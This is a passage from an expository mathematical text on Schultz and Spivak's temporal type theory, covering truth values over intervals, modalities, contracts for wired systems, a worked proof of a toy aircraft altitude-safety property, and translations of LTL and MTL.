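Schultz and Spivak replace the real line with the interval domain. Its points are the closed intervals [d, u] with d ≤ u, including the single instants [r, r]. The open set (a, b) now consists of all points [d, u] with a < d and u < b. The point [1, 5] belongs to (0, 6), but it does not belong to (0, 4), which ends too early, or to (2, 6), which starts too late. The sets (0, 4) and (2, 6) therefore no longer cover (0, 6), and the rule can be true on both of them and false on (0, 6). A steadily falling signal breaks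 the rule on (0, 6), for instance between times 0.5 and 5.5.

We can draw each closed interval as a dot whose horizontal position is its midpoint and whose height is half its length. The set (0, 4) is then a triangle with its base on the time axis and its top at height 2, and (2, 6) is the same triangle moved 2 units to the right. Their sides cross at height 1 above time 3. The dot for [1, 5] is at height 2 above the same time, so it lies between the two tops, outside both triangles. The triangle for (0, 6), whose top is at height 3, contains that dot.

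The last kind of gluing uses all the intervals strictly inside (a, b), which together cover (a, b). Schultz and Spivak call the corresponding condition continuity gluing. The roughly monotonic rule satisfies it, because any two times in (a, b) also lie in some interval strictly inside (a, b). The property "f is bounded" fails it, because tan t is bounded on every interval strictly inside (−π/2, π/2) but not on the whole interval. The logic therefore cannot treat boundedness as a property of a signal.

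### Lengths instead of dates

Intervals in the interval domain still have fixed positions in time, so nothing relates a behavior over (0, 3) to its shifted copy over (2, 5). This makes it awkward to describe a delay, where the same behavior occurs two seconds later. Schultz and Spivak remove these positions by identifying intervals that differ only by a shift.

The result is the category Int again, but with different covers. A behavior type is now a presheaf on Int that satisfies continuity gluing, which means that its sections of length ℓ correspond exactly to compatible choices of sections on all the subintervals that leave out some time at both ends. These behavior types form the topos whose logic we will use.

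We bring an earlier sheaf or presheaf on Int into this topos by taking such compatible choices as its new sections. For example, continuous curves on closed intervals become continuous curves on open intervals. The same conversion turns a safety contract into a subtype of the signals at the ports, so machines and contracts are now objects of one category.

One drawback of this is that matching sections of a behavior type no longer have to glue, so the earlier argument that builds long continuations out of short ones applies only to types that also satisfy the old gluing condition. Germs also change. No interval fits strictly inside an instant, so every behavior type has exactly one section of length zero, which carries no information. To find the state at an instant, we have to look at sections over arbitrarily short intervals around it.

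Schultz and Spivak work with four toposes, which differ in whether intervals have dates and whether matching behaviors must glue.

| | Matching behaviors always glue | Matching behaviors may fail to glue |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals have dates | sheaves on the real line | sheaves on the interval domain |
| Intervals have only lengths | pointwise behavior types | all behavior types |

### Truth values

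In a type theory, every expression has a type. Here the types are behavior types, and x : X means that x is a behavior of type X. Statements have the type Prop, which is also a behavior type. A section of Prop over an interval J records the subintervals of J on which a statement is true. Schultz and Spivak therefore describe properties of behavior as "compliant when" questions instead of yes/no questions.

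A collection of subintervals must meet two conditions to be a truth value. If it contains an interval, it must contain every smaller interval inside that interval. If it contains all the intervals strictly inside some interval, it must contain that interval too.

If the temperature of the room from the first section rises steadily from 18 to 26 degrees in two hours, at 4 degrees per hour, then the statement "the temperature varies by at most 5 degrees" is true on exactly those subintervals that last at most 1.25 hours. We can draw this truth value as a curve whose height at each time m is half the length of the longest interval centered at m on which the statement is true. The curve is flat at 0.625 hours in the middle and slopes down to 0 at either end of the run, where only shorter intervals fit.

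The statement "the temperature is above 20 degrees" is true on every subinterval of the last hour and a half, so its curve is a full triangle over that period, with a height of 0.75 hours. Schultz and Spivak prove that the truth values over an interval correspond exactly to the curves that start and end at 0 and are never steeper than 1.

A statement P(x) about behaviors x : X also defines a subtype, {x : X | P(x)}. Its sections are the behaviors that satisfy P throughout their interval.

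### And, or, not, for all, exists

The logic uses the ordinary symbols, but their meanings must account for subintervals. *A topos-theoretic approach to systems and behavior* (Spivak and Schultz, 2019) lists the general rules for a topos of sheaves. For behavior types, these rules become the following.

| Statement | True on an interval J if |
|---|---|
| P ∧ Q ("and") | P and Q are both true on J |
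| P ∨ Q ("or") | P is true on J, or Q is true on J |
| P ⇒ Q ("implies") | Q is true on every subinterval of J on which P is true |
| ¬P ("not") | P is not true on any subinterval of J |
| ∀(x : X). P(x) ("for all") | for every subinterval of J and every section x of X over it, P(x) is true there |
| ∃(x : X). P(x) ("exists") | every interval strictly inside J has a section x of X for which P(x) is true there |

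In this topos, "P or Q" is true on an interval J only if P is true on J or Q is true on J. In most toposes, "P or Q" can also be true because P is true on some pieces of a cover and Q on the others. To see why that adds no new cases here, suppose P fails on one interval strictly inside J and Q fails on another. Some larger interval, still strictly inside J, contains both, and neither P nor Q is true on it. So if every interval strictly inside J satisfies P or Q, then one of the two statements is true on all of them, and therefore on J.

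The rule for "exists" allows a different x on each smaller interval. For example, the statement "there exists a constant c with tan t ≤ c" is true over (−π/2, π/2) because each smaller interval has such a constant, although no single constant works for all of them.

The statement "P or not P" can fail. Suppose a room is above 20 degrees for the first 5 minutes of a 10-minute run and below 20 degrees after that, and let P be "the temperature is above 20." P is not true on (0, 10), and neither is "not P", because P is true on the subinterval (0, 5). "P or not P" is therefore not true on (0, 10), although it is true on (0, 5) and on (5, 10).

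Negation is especially misleading for rules about durations. Let P be "the temperature varies by at most 5 degrees," in the room that warms by 8 degrees in two hours. P is false over the two hours, but ¬P is not true on any interval, because every interval contains short ones on which the temperature varies by at most 5 degrees. So an engineer who writes ¬P to mean "the rule is broken" has written a statement that no continuous signal satisfies.

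To prove "P or Q," one must therefore normally prove P or prove Q, and to prove that something exists, one has to supply it. Assuming ¬P and deriving a contradiction proves only ¬¬P, which Schultz and Spivak interpret as "almost always." In the example of the warming room, ¬¬P is true on every interval even though P is false over the two hours.

### Clocks

A formula cannot refer to noon, or to the moment ten seconds from now, without dates. Schultz and Spivak reintroduce clocks as a behavior type called Time. A section of Time of length ℓ is a pair of readings (d, u) with u − d = ℓ, which represents a perfect clock that reads d at the start and u at the end. Over 5 seconds, one clock runs from 0 to 5 and another from 100 to 105. If we trim 1 second from the left and 2 from the right, the first clock runs from 1 to 3.

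A statement that depends on the date contains a variable t : Time. For instance, "3 < t" is true on the intervals over which the clock reads more than 3. A statement beginning with ∀(t : Time) covers every setting of the clock, so it can measure durations but not single out a date. Schultz and Spivak suggest thinking of the point where the clock reads zero as "now," even when that point lies outside the interval.

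The logic defines Time using its only undefined symbol, a predicate that means "moves at unit speed." The predicate applies to quantities whose values are intervals, since a clock shows a range of readings over any stretch of time. The axioms imply that adding a constant to a clock gives another clock, and that any two clocks differ by exactly one constant.

### Modalities

A clock variable t stands for the whole course of a clock, so stating that P is true at t = 3 requires another device. Schultz and Spivak use modalities. A modality is an operation j on statements that obeys three laws: P implies jP, jjP implies jP, and if P implies Q, then jP implies jQ. Each modality corresponds to a smaller topos, in which one ignores part of the timeline.

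Two of the modalities refer to a clock t and a closed interval [a, b] of readings. Both use the statement

U := (a < t) ∨ (t < b),

which is true on J unless J starts before a and ends after b. In other words, U means "[a, b] does not fit inside J." Spivak and Schultz define

↓[a, b] P := P ∨ U,

@[a, b] P := (P ⇒ U) ⇒ U.

Both are automatically true on any interval J that does not contain [a, b]. If J contains [a, b], ↓[a, b] P requires P to be true on all of J. When a = b = 0, it constrains only intervals that contain "now."

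In the formula for @, on an interval J that contains [a, b], P ⇒ U means that no subinterval containing [a, b] satisfies P. The whole formula requires every subinterval of J that contains [a, b] to have a subinterval that also contains [a, b] and satisfies P. This happens exactly when P is true on some interval slightly larger than [a, b]. So @[a, b] P means "P is true during [a, b]," and @[r, r] P means "P is true at the moment r."

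Suppose a room is above 20 degrees only between minutes 2 and 5 of a 10-minute run, and the clock starts at 0. Let P be "the temperature is above 20." Then @[3, 4] P is true on (0, 10) because P is true on (2, 5), but ↓[3, 4] P is false on (0, 10) because the room is not above 20 degrees for the whole run.

The third modality, π, stands for pointwise truth and needs no particular clock:

π P := ∀(t : Time). @[0, 0] P.

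The zero of the clock may be at any instant, so πP means that around every instant there is some short interval on which P is true. Applying π does not change a statement such as "the temperature is above 20," but it turns "the temperature varies by at most 5 degrees" into a statement that is true of every continuous temperature. The roughly monotonic rule also no longer constrains anything under π. Pointwise truth therefore has the same defect as truth on the real line, and an engineer should not apply π to a rule about durations.

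### One rule on three intervals

Spivak and Schultz illustrate the logic with the rule "Whenever I touch blue, I'll spend 1 full sec. on blue within 5 sec's." Suppose x is the position of someone who walks across a floor with a blue patch, and let B(x) mean that x is on the patch. In the logic, the rule is

∀(t : Time). @[0, 0] B(x) ⇒ ∃(r : R). 0 ≤ r ≤ 5 ∧ @[r, r + 1] B(x).

The clock's zero is a moment when the walker touches blue. The number r is the delay before the walker starts a full second on blue.

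Suppose the walker is on the patch between seconds 2 and 2.4 and again between seconds 9 and 12. The rule then has the following truth values.

| Interval | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 7) | true | the walker could still meet the deadline for the first visit |
| (3, 12) | true | the interval omits the first visit, and the second is long enough |
| (0, 12) | false | no full second on blue starts within 5 seconds of the first visit |

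The first row follows from the formula. If a touch occurs at second 2.2 and r = 5, the required second on blue runs from 8.2 − 1 = 7.2 to 8.2. It does not fit inside (0, 7), so the statement is true under the modality. In general, the rule can fail only on an interval that extends more than 6 seconds beyond a touch. The first two intervals overlap and together span the third, so this is another rule that would be empty on the real line.

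The vacuous truth of @ can also make a formula too strong. The thermostat in the earlier example must be calling for heat whenever the temperature T has been below 19 degrees for a full minute. With t in minutes and on(c) for "the signal c is a call," one might write

∀(t : Time). @[−1, 0] (T < 19) ⇒ @[0, 0] on(c).

Consider a short interval that contains "now" but not the whole minute before it. The minute does not fit, so the premise is true there whatever the temperature was. The conclusion must then be true too. This formula therefore requires a call at every instant, however warm the room is. We can repair it by applying the modality from the premise to the conclusion as well:

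∀(t : Time). @[−1, 0] (T < 19) ⇒ @[−1, 0] @[0, 0] on(c).

If the minute does not fit in the interval, both sides of the formula are now true, and the formula requires a call only after a full minute below 19 degrees. The rule about the blue patch does not need this repair, because if the touch lies outside the interval, taking r = 0 gives a one-second period that does not fit either.

### Signals and their derivatives

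The thermostat rule compares a temperature with a number, so the logic needs real numbers and real-valued signals. It defines both from the rational numbers with Dedekind's method, which represents a real number by the rationals below it and the rationals above it. Two predicates, δ and υ, describe these rationals, where δ(q) means "q is below the number" and υ(q) means "q is above it." Among other conditions, no rational may be both below and above the number. The number must also be located, meaning that for any rationals q < q′, δ(q) or υ(q′) is true.

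A changing temperature fails this last condition. Suppose T rises from 18 to 22 degrees, and take q = 19 and q′ = 21. Neither "19 < T" nor "T < 21" holds throughout the interval. The type R of real numbers therefore contains only constants, which suits quantities such as the delay r in the rule above.

Schultz and Spivak obtain changing signals by applying the modality π to the conditions. A signal is then located if, around every instant, there is a short interval on which one of the two statements is true. T meets this condition because at every instant it is above 19 or below 21. The resulting type consists of the continuous functions of time. Dropping locatedness but keeping the other conditions gives signals whose values are intervals. These signals are useful for quantities that jump.

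The derivative of a signal x is such an interval-valued signal, ẋ. On a given interval of time, q₁ < ẋ < q₂ means that for all clock readings r₁ < r₂ in it, the average rate of change

(x(r₂) − x(r₁)) / (r₂ − r₁)

lies between q₁ and q₂. Here x(r) is the value of x that one obtains with the modality @[r, r]. If x = t², for example, this quotient equals r₁ + r₂. Between the times 1 and 2 it ranges from 2 to 4, and between 1.4 and 1.6 it ranges from 2.8 to 3.2. As the interval shrinks toward 1.5, the range shrinks to the usual derivative, 3.

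This definition works for every continuous signal, even one with a corner. When the plane climbs at 10 meters per second and then immediately descends at the same rate, the derivative of its altitude at the top is the interval from −10 to 10. The type of smooth curves described earlier excludes this flight path.

With the definition above, ẋ is the ordinary derivative if x is differentiable and its derivative is continuous. Spivak and Schultz require only that x be differentiable. But the function t² sin(1/t), with the value 0 at t = 0, has derivative 0 there, while its average rates of change arbitrarily close to 0 come close to both −1 and 1, so the definition gives the interval from −1 to 1. Models in engineering rarely contain such functions.

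Schultz and Spivak prove inside the logic that differentiation is linear and obeys the product rule. A differential equation is therefore a formula about x and ẋ that one can combine with "and," "implies" and the other logical symbols. An engineer who knows an aircraft's dynamics only approximately can replace an equation f(ẋ, x, a) = 0 with −2 < f(ẋ, x, a) < 2.

### Axioms and soundness

The complete language of the topos is infinite because it has a name for every behavior type and every morphism. Temporal type theory is a finite part of it, for people who want to write proofs without studying toposes. It adds ten axioms and the predicate that defines Time to the ordinary rules of constructive logic and two standard principles about when statements and functions are equal.

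One of the axioms says that for a real number r and a rational q, either q < r or not, and likewise for r < q. It is true because r is constant, and Schultz and Spivak derive from it that any two real numbers are either equal or one is greater than the other. Another axiom concerns a constant type C, such as the natural numbers:

[∀(c : C). P ∨ Q(c)] ⇒ [P ∨ ∀(c : C). Q(c)].

To check that an axiom is sound, we translate it into a claim about intervals and prove the claim. For this axiom, suppose the left side is true on J. Then for each c, either P or Q(c) is true on J. If P is true on J, so is the right side. If P is not true on J, then Q(c) is true on J for every c, so the right side is also true. The argument relies on the meaning of "or" in this topos. It would fail if "P or Q(c)" could be true on J when P was true on only some pieces of J and Q(c) on the others.

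Schultz and Spivak prove that all ten axioms are sound. The rules of constructive logic are sound in every topos, so anything one can prove from the axioms is true of behavior types. The axioms are therefore consistent, because a contradiction would also have to be true in the topos. So a person or a program can check a proof by its form alone, without referring to sheaves.

The converse does not hold. Schultz and Spivak see "little hope" that any finite set of axioms could prove everything that is true in this topos. If an engineer cannot prove that a system is safe, the system may be unsafe, or the axioms may be too weak to prove it.

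Schultz and Spivak chose the axioms partly as a matter of taste. They wanted a small number of simple axioms that express geometric facts about the topos and are strong enough for their airspace case study. These aims sometimes conflicted, and Schultz and Spivak admit that two of the axioms are convoluted and unintuitive but included for their power.

### Contracts as formulas

In *A higher-order temporal logic for dynamical systems*, Spivak, Schultz and Vasilakopoulou treat each box in a wiring diagram as a relation on its wires, which in a topos is a map from the signals on those wires to the truth values. A contract on a box with inputs A and outputs B is therefore a predicate C(a, b). A machine with internal behaviors S validates it if

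∀(s : S). C(in(s), out(s)).

This statement is true, by the meaning of "for all," if C allows the input and output of every internal behavior over every interval, which is the earlier definition of validation.

For several components wired together, let C again be their joint contract, y the outer input and b the list of inner outputs, with φ and ψ describing the wires as before. The composite contract on y and an outer output z is

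D(y, z) := ∃(b : B). C(φ(y, b), b) ∧ z = ψ(b).

The variables after "exists" are the signals on the hidden wires. Because of the local meaning of "exists," D allows an outer behavior over J if suitable hidden signals exist over every interval strictly inside J. This is slightly more permissive than the earlier definition, which required hidden signals over all of J.

D is the strongest contract on the outer ports that follows from the components' contracts. It follows from them because D requires only that some b satisfy them, and the actual signals do. Now let E(y, z) be any other contract that follows from the components' contracts. If D(y, z) is true, then some b satisfies those contracts, so E(y, z) is true. Since b does not occur in E, this shows that D implies E.

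In the heating example, the outer signal is the temperature T. The hidden signals are the call c and the heat q, in degrees per minute. Heat may jump when a call starts, so q is an interval-valued signal, and we compare it with other quantities by the lower ends of the intervals. The room and furnace contracts are

Room(T, q) := Ṫ ≥ q − 0.5,

Furnace(c, q) := q ≥ 0 ∧ (on(c) ⇒ q ≥ 2).

If Thermostat(T, c) is the repaired formula from above, the strongest contract on the temperature is

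∃c. ∃q. Room(T, q) ∧ Thermostat(T, c) ∧ Furnace(c, q).

We can prove that the room stays warm enough by deriving the target from the three contracts for arbitrary T, c and q, without simplifying this formula. The earlier proof does this informally, but it begins with a case split on whether the later temperature is at least 19 degrees. This split is valid at a single moment but may be invalid over an interval, so the formal proof has to make it inside a modality @[r, r].

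A machine without behaviors still validates every contract, but the logic can express the missing condition as

∃(s : S). ⊤,

where ⊤ is the statement that is always true. Over an interval of length ℓ, the formula is true if the machine has behaviors of every length below ℓ. For the earlier thermostat model whose sections last at most 50 seconds, it is false over a full minute.

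## A worked proof: keeping an aircraft at a safe altitude

In the last chapter of their book, Schultz and Spivak prove a property of an airplane. They call the example a toy and an extreme simplification of the airspace system. They use it to show that a single proof in temporal type theory can combine continuous motion, discrete commands and a time delay. They say that engineers currently combine guarantees of this kind in their heads, and that doubling the number of planes in the sky may require something better.

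### From many aircraft to one

The full problem is to keep pairs of airplanes at a safe distance from each other. Schultz and Spivak reduce this to one airplane that has to reach a safe height above the ground. Three components form a loop:

- The collision avoidance device measures the airplane's altitude and commands "climb" or "level."
- The pilot passes each command on after a fixed delay and does nothing else.
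- The airplane responds instantly, by climbing at a fixed rate or by flying level.

The loop has three signals. The altitude a is a continuous function of time. The device's command T and the pilot's command P are walks through a graph with two vertices, "level" and "climb," so each command lasts for a while and then switches instantly.

The model also has four positive constants. In the calculations below, the safe altitude (safe) is 1,000 meters, the device's extra margin (margin) is 50 meters, the pilot's delay (delay) is 5 seconds and the climb rate (rate) is 10 meters per second. These numbers are only examples, since the proof works for any positive values.

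### The contracts

The proof starts from one assumption about the altitude and one contract for each component.

| | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | The margin is positive, and the airplane is never below ground. | margin > 0 ∧ a ≥ 0 |
| Device | It commands "level" above 1,050 meters and "climb" below. | (a > safe + margin ⇒ T = level) ∧ (a < safe + margin ⇒ T = climb) |
| Airplane | It keeps its altitude on "level" and gains 10 meters per second on "climb." | (P = level ⇒ ȧ = 0) ∧ (P = climb ⇒ ȧ = rate) |
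| Pilot | P repeats T five seconds later. | given below |

At exactly 1,050 meters, the device may give either command.

The pilot's formula uses one more modality, ↑. The statement ↑[d, u] Q is true on an interval if Q is true on every part of it that lies between the clock readings d and u. The contract requires, for all d < u and for each of the two commands v,

↓[d, u + delay] ↑[d, u] (T = v) ⇔ ↓[d, u + delay] ↑[d + delay, u + delay] (P = v).

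For example, if the device commands "climb" from second 0 to second 100, the pilot commands "climb" from second 5 to second 105. The modality ↓ makes both sides true on any interval that does not contain the whole period from d to u + delay. So a recording that begins at second 3 puts no condition on the pilot's command at second 5, because it does not show what the device commanded at second 0.

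### The theorem

Let M = delay + safe/rate. Schultz and Spivak prove that the contracts imply

∀(t : Time). ↓[0, 0] (t > M ⇒ a ≥ safe).

With the numbers above, M = 5 + 1,000/10 = 105 seconds. The airplane is at 1,000 meters or higher whenever the clock reads more than 105 seconds, whatever its altitude was when the clock read zero.

The modality ↓[0, 0] restricts this claim to intervals that contain the zero of the clock. Without it, the theorem would be false, because a recording that begins at second 104 may start with the airplane on the ground. Two seconds later, the airplane will have gained at most 20 meters.

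The deadline makes this a safety property, because an observer who watches for more than 105 seconds and then sees the airplane below 1,000 meters has refuted it.

### The altitude never decreases

The proof begins with a lemma that the altitude never decreases. The airplane's contract allows only the rates 0 and 10, but the lemma doesn't follow immediately. On an interval during which the pilot switches from "level" to "climb," neither P = level nor P = climb is true, so the contract determines the rate before the switch and after it, but not over the whole interval.

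Schultz and Spivak close this gap with double negation, which they read as "almost always." A command switches only finitely many times in a finite interval, so it is almost always "level" or "climb," and the altitude's rate of change is almost always at least zero. In their logic, ȧ ≥ 0 means "not ȧ < 0," and a negated statement that is almost always true is simply true. Informally, if the altitude were falling throughout some interval, it would also be falling throughout some smaller interval with no switch, but there the contract requires a rate of 0 or 10.

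The step from rates to altitudes uses a result from earlier in the book. If the derivative of a continuous signal is at least r throughout a period, so is the signal's average rate of change over that period. Taking r = 0 gives the lemma. The lemma also depends on the behavior type of a, because a signal that could jump might drop at the instant of a switch.

### The main argument

The rest of the proof looks at the altitude at second 100, which is safe/rate.

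1. At second 100, the altitude is above 1,000 meters or below 1,050 meters. One of these must be true at any instant because the altitude is a located signal and the margin is positive.
2. Suppose it is above 1,000 meters. By the lemma, it stays above 1,000 meters, and the proof is finished.
3. Suppose instead that it is below 1,050 meters. By the lemma, it was also below 1,050 meters at every moment from second 0 to second 100.
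4. By the device's contract, T is "climb" from second 0 to second 100.
5. By the pilot's contract, P is "climb" from second 5 to second 105.
6. By the airplane's contract, the altitude rises at 10 meters per second during these 100 seconds. The result about average rates, with r = 10, gives a gain of at least 1,000 meters.
7. The altitude at second 5 was at least 0, by the assumption about the altitude. At second 105 it is therefore at least 1,000 meters, and by the lemma it stays there.

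The two alternatives in step 1 overlap, since an altitude of 1,020 meters satisfies both. Locatedness provides only overlapping alternatives, so the proof needs a positive margin. The theorem is still true with a margin of zero, because at a single instant one can split the cases at exactly 1,000 meters.

The margin also allows for altimeter error. Suppose the altimeter can read up to 30 meters too high. Whenever the true altitude is below 1,020 meters, the reading is below 1,050 meters and the device commands "climb." The same proof then works with a margin of 20 meters.

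The proof does not use the rule that the device commands "level" above 1,050 meters. A device that always commands "climb" would also satisfy the theorem, and the airplane would never stop climbing. An engineer who wants a maximum altitude has to state and prove it separately.

### A run that takes the full 105 seconds

The following run satisfies all the contracts, so they don't imply the theorem trivially, as they would if no signals could satisfy them all. In this run, the pilot flies level for the first five seconds, following a command issued before the run began.

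| Seconds | Device | Pilot | Altitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | climb | level | 0 m |
| 5 to 110 | climb | climb | rises from 0 to 1,050 m |
| 110 to 115 | level | climb | rises from 1,050 to 1,100 m |
| after 115 | level | level | 1,100 m |

The airplane reaches 1,000 meters at exactly second 105, so no smaller value of M would work. It levels off 50 meters above the device's threshold because the pilot keeps climbing for five seconds after the device has commanded "level."

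### An airplane that can descend

Suppose the device commands "descend" instead of "level" above its threshold, and the airplane then loses 10 meters of altitude per second. This changes the airplane's contract, and the lemma fails. Steps 2, 3 and 7 depend on the lemma.

The theorem now holds only if the margin is large enough. When the airplane descends past the threshold, the device commands "climb," but the pilot continues to descend for another five seconds, and the airplane loses 50 meters. With a margin of 50 meters, it drops from 1,050 to 1,000 meters and then climbs. With a margin of 20 meters, it drops from 1,020 to 970 meters, which is below the safe altitude.

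If the margin is at least the descent rate times the delay, we can prove the theorem another way. Once the airplane has reached the threshold, it never falls below 1,000 meters, by the same argument that showed the room stays above 18.5 degrees in the heating example. If it has not reached the threshold by second 100, the device has commanded "climb" the whole time. Steps 5 and 6 show that the airplane then reaches 1,000 meters by second 105, and it continues to climb until it reaches the threshold.

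### A delay that varies

A real pilot does not take exactly five seconds every time. If the delay can be anything from 3 to 7 seconds, the pilot's contract is false, and step 5 no longer follows. A weaker contract is enough, however. Suppose the pilot is climbing whenever the device has commanded "climb" without interruption for the past 7 seconds:

∀(t : Time). @[−7, 0] (T = climb) ⇒ @[−7, 0] @[0, 0] (P = climb).

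This formula has the same form as the repaired thermostat rule, but we now split the cases at second 107 instead of second 100. If the altitude is below 1,050 meters at that time, the device has commanded "climb" since second 0, so the pilot has been climbing since second 7 at the latest. That is 100 seconds of climbing, enough to bring the airplane to 1,000 meters by second 107. In general, the guaranteed time is the longest possible delay plus safe/rate. If the delay has no upper limit, the contracts don't guarantee any such time.

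The proof also works with a weaker assumption about the climb rate. The airplane must gain at least 10 meters per second on "climb" and lose no height on "level." In their slides, Spivak and Schultz call the constant the "maximal ascent rate," but the proof needs a minimum. If 10 meters per second were only a maximum, the airplane could climb at 1 meter per second and take over 16 minutes to reach 1,000 meters. If the airplane takes 4 seconds to reach its full climb rate, those seconds add to the delay, and the guaranteed time becomes 109 seconds.

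### Two aircraft

Schultz and Spivak suggest applying their model to two airplanes by letting a be the difference in altitude between them. If the lower airplane keeps a constant altitude, the theorem applies unchanged, and after 105 seconds the upper airplane is at least 1,000 meters above the lower one.

The airplane's contract fails if the lower airplane changes its altitude. If both climb at 10 meters per second, the difference in altitude stays the same even though the upper airplane is climbing. If the lower airplane climbs while the upper one flies level, the difference shrinks, and the lemma fails too. The proof would need a contract for the lower airplane, for example that it does not climb while the difference is too small. Its pilot also reacts with a delay, so the margin would have to cover the height the airplane gains in that time.

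The assumption a ≥ 0 also becomes much stronger, since it now means that the upper airplane never drops below the lower one, rather than that a single airplane is not underground. Spivak, Schultz and Vasilakopoulou give "If I know you're close below me, I'll move up" as an example of the constraint that a plane places on the shared signals. Two airplanes at the same altitude cannot apply this rule until their devices agree which should climb.

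The theorem does not exclude a collision during the first 105 seconds, since a may be 0 at the start. A vertical separation of only 300 meters is guaranteed after 5 + 30 = 35 seconds. If the airplanes approach each other at 400 meters per second, they cover 14 kilometers in that time, so the device has to act while they are at least that far apart. The model cannot express this condition because it has no horizontal positions.

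### A collision avoidance system with real flight dynamics

Speranzon and colleagues worked on the same problem with more detailed models of the device and the aircraft. They describe the aircraft as three subsystems. Speranzon and Varadarajan were at Honeywell, and NASA funded the work.

The collision logic is a transition system with the states "level flight," "climb" and "descend," and it starts in level flight. Once every period τ, it receives the current maneuver and altitude of both aircraft. These data determine one of five input labels, which together with the current state determines the next advice. One parameter is the smallest altitude difference at which the device need not tell a pilot to act.

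The pilot turns the advice into one of three elevator positions, without any delay.

The flight dynamics are a linear differential equation, ẋ = Ax + Bu, where u is the elevator position. The state x consists of the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the pitch rate, the pitch angle and the altitude. The equation assumes small deviations from steady cruise, with constant thrust and speed. Speranzon and colleagues don't give numerical values for the matrices A and B.

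Speranzon and colleagues use the timer and the pullback described earlier to join the collision logic to continuous flight. The timer turns the logic's graphs into interval sheaves, and the pullback keeps only the pairs of device runs and flight paths that have the same elevator signal.

Suppose τ is 2 seconds and the device advises level flight for 4 seconds, a climb for 4 seconds and level flight for 2 more. The elevator is then neutral, raised and neutral again for the same lengths of time. For each starting state of the airplane, the flight equation has exactly one solution with this elevator signal. The device run and this solution together form one section of length 10 of the composite machine.

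### What the second model establishes

The result is a composite machine, and its construction relies on the general theorem of Schultz and colleagues that machines compose. Speranzon and colleagues do not prove that the composite machine keeps aircraft apart.

No separation theorem could hold for this composite as it stands. Its input can be any sequence of the five labels, and no wire carries the airplane's altitude back to the collision logic, so the composite allows runs in which the device keeps receiving the label for "no danger" while the airplane descends toward another airplane. To exclude these runs, an engineer would have to feed the altitude back to the collision logic and add a second aircraft to the model.

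The model also simplifies how TCAS reverses its advice. Speranzon and colleagues explain that the device can do this if the intruding aircraft does not follow the advice it received. Their transition system has no direct transition from "climb" to "descend," so a reversal takes at least one extra period of level flight.

They do give an example contract for the airplane. It requires the pitch angle to stay constant on the command "level," to increase at a fixed rate on "climb," and to decrease at the same rate on "descend." This contract resembles the one in the altitude proof but would not support the same argument. In their flight model, the climb rate is approximately the forward speed times the pitch angle, so an airplane flying at 200 meters per second with a pitch angle of 0.05 radians climbs at 10 meters per second. If its pilot then receives the command "level," the contract keeps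 the pitch angle at 0.05 radians, and the airplane continues to climb.

The flight model does not satisfy this contract either. The pitch rate is a state variable in the model, so it changes continuously, but the contract requires it to jump whenever the advice changes from "level" to "climb." A usable contract would have to give the airplane time to respond and then bound its climb rate. The engineer could add the response time to the pilot's delay, as in the example where the airplane needs 4 seconds to reach its full climb rate.

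The collision logic would also add to the delay, because it updates its advice only once per period. With τ = 1 second, the advice may be up to a second out of date at the start, so the guaranteed time in the altitude proof would rise from 105 to 106 seconds.

Speranzon and colleagues admit that for an example this simple the approach looks "overwhelmingly complicated, with little or no gain." They expect it to be more useful in larger systems, but they did not test this, citing a lack of tools.

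## Software support and the link to other temporal logics

Engineers who verify software usually state a requirement in a simpler temporal logic and run a model checker, rather than write a proof by hand like the altitude proof. A model checker is a program that examines all runs of a finite model and either confirms the requirement or returns a run that breaks it. Schultz and Spivak want to use such results inside temporal type theory, so they translate the simpler logics into it.

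### Linear and metric temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a single run of a system, and each of its statements is true or false at each moment of the run. Besides "and," "or" and "not," it has operators such as "always P," "eventually P" and "P until Q." "P until Q" means that Q becomes true at some point and P is true until then. For a warning device, "alarm until acknowledged" is true at second 2 if the alarm sounds continuously from then until the pilot acknowledges it at second 9. The statement is false if the pilot never acknowledges the alarm. Kamp proved in 1968 that LTL with "since," the counterpart of "until" for the past, can express exactly what first-order logic can express about properties of single moments and their order (Kamp's theorem).

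Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time bounds to these operators. "Until" takes an interval (d, u), and Q must become true more than d and less than u seconds from now. MTL can therefore express a deadline, such as "an alert within five seconds." LTL on a continuous time-line cannot, because its formulas depend only on the order of moments. Kamp's theorem has been extended to MTL, using a first-order logic that can also add rational numbers to times.

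### Translating "until"

In temporal type theory, a basic property P of LTL becomes a predicate P(t) on clocks t : Time. Schultz and Spivak first write "P until Q" as

(P U Q)(t₀) := ∃(t : Time). t₀ ≤ t ∧ Q(t) ∧ ∀(t′ : Time). (t₀ ≤ t′ ≤ t) ⇒ P(t′).

In words, Q is true at some time t, at or after t₀, and P is true at every time from t₀ to t, including t itself. The alarm therefore has to be sounding at the instant of the acknowledgement. The introduction to their book gives a version with strict inequalities, which does not require this. Anyone who imports a claim has to find out which version the model checker uses.

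For MTL, the condition t₀ + d < t < t₀ + u replaces t₀ ≤ t. Temporal type theory can already add a number to a clock, so this needs no new symbols.

LTL is classical, meaning that "P or not P" is always true, while temporal type theory is constructive. Schultz and Spivak therefore require every basic property to be decidable, so that P(t) ∨ ¬P(t) is true for every t, and they put a double negation in front of "exists." The main operators then become the following.

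| LTL | Temporal type theory |
|---|---|
| next P | P(t₀ + 1) |
| always P | ∀(t : Time). t₀ ≤ t ⇒ P(t) |
| eventually P | ¬¬∃(t : Time). t₀ ≤ t ∧ P(t) |
| P until Q | ¬¬ followed by the formula above |

The usual equivalences can be proved for these translations. For example, "eventually P" is equivalent to "not always not P." *Temporal Landscapes* (Fong, Speranzon and Spivak, 2019) states that proofs from LTL and from a variant of MTL are valid in temporal type theory. Schultz and Spivak believe all the other temporal logics can be embedded too, but do not prove it.

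Fong and colleagues give an example of how double negation can lose information. Agent A is in a room from time 0 to time 3, and agent B from time 2 to time 4. Let Occ mean that the same agent stays in the room throughout an interval. From 1.5 to 3.5, Occ is false, but ¬¬Occ is true because the room is never empty. If an emergency light signals danger only by blinking twice, and it blinks at 1.5 and 3.5, neither agent sees both blinks. In LTL, the property "the room is occupied" is true or false at each moment, which corresponds to ¬¬Occ. To express Occ, an engineer would need a separate property for each agent.

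### "Eventually" as a safety property

Schultz and Spivak state that every property in their logic is a safety property. "Eventually P" is the standard example of a liveness property, so its translation into their logic seems to contradict this claim.

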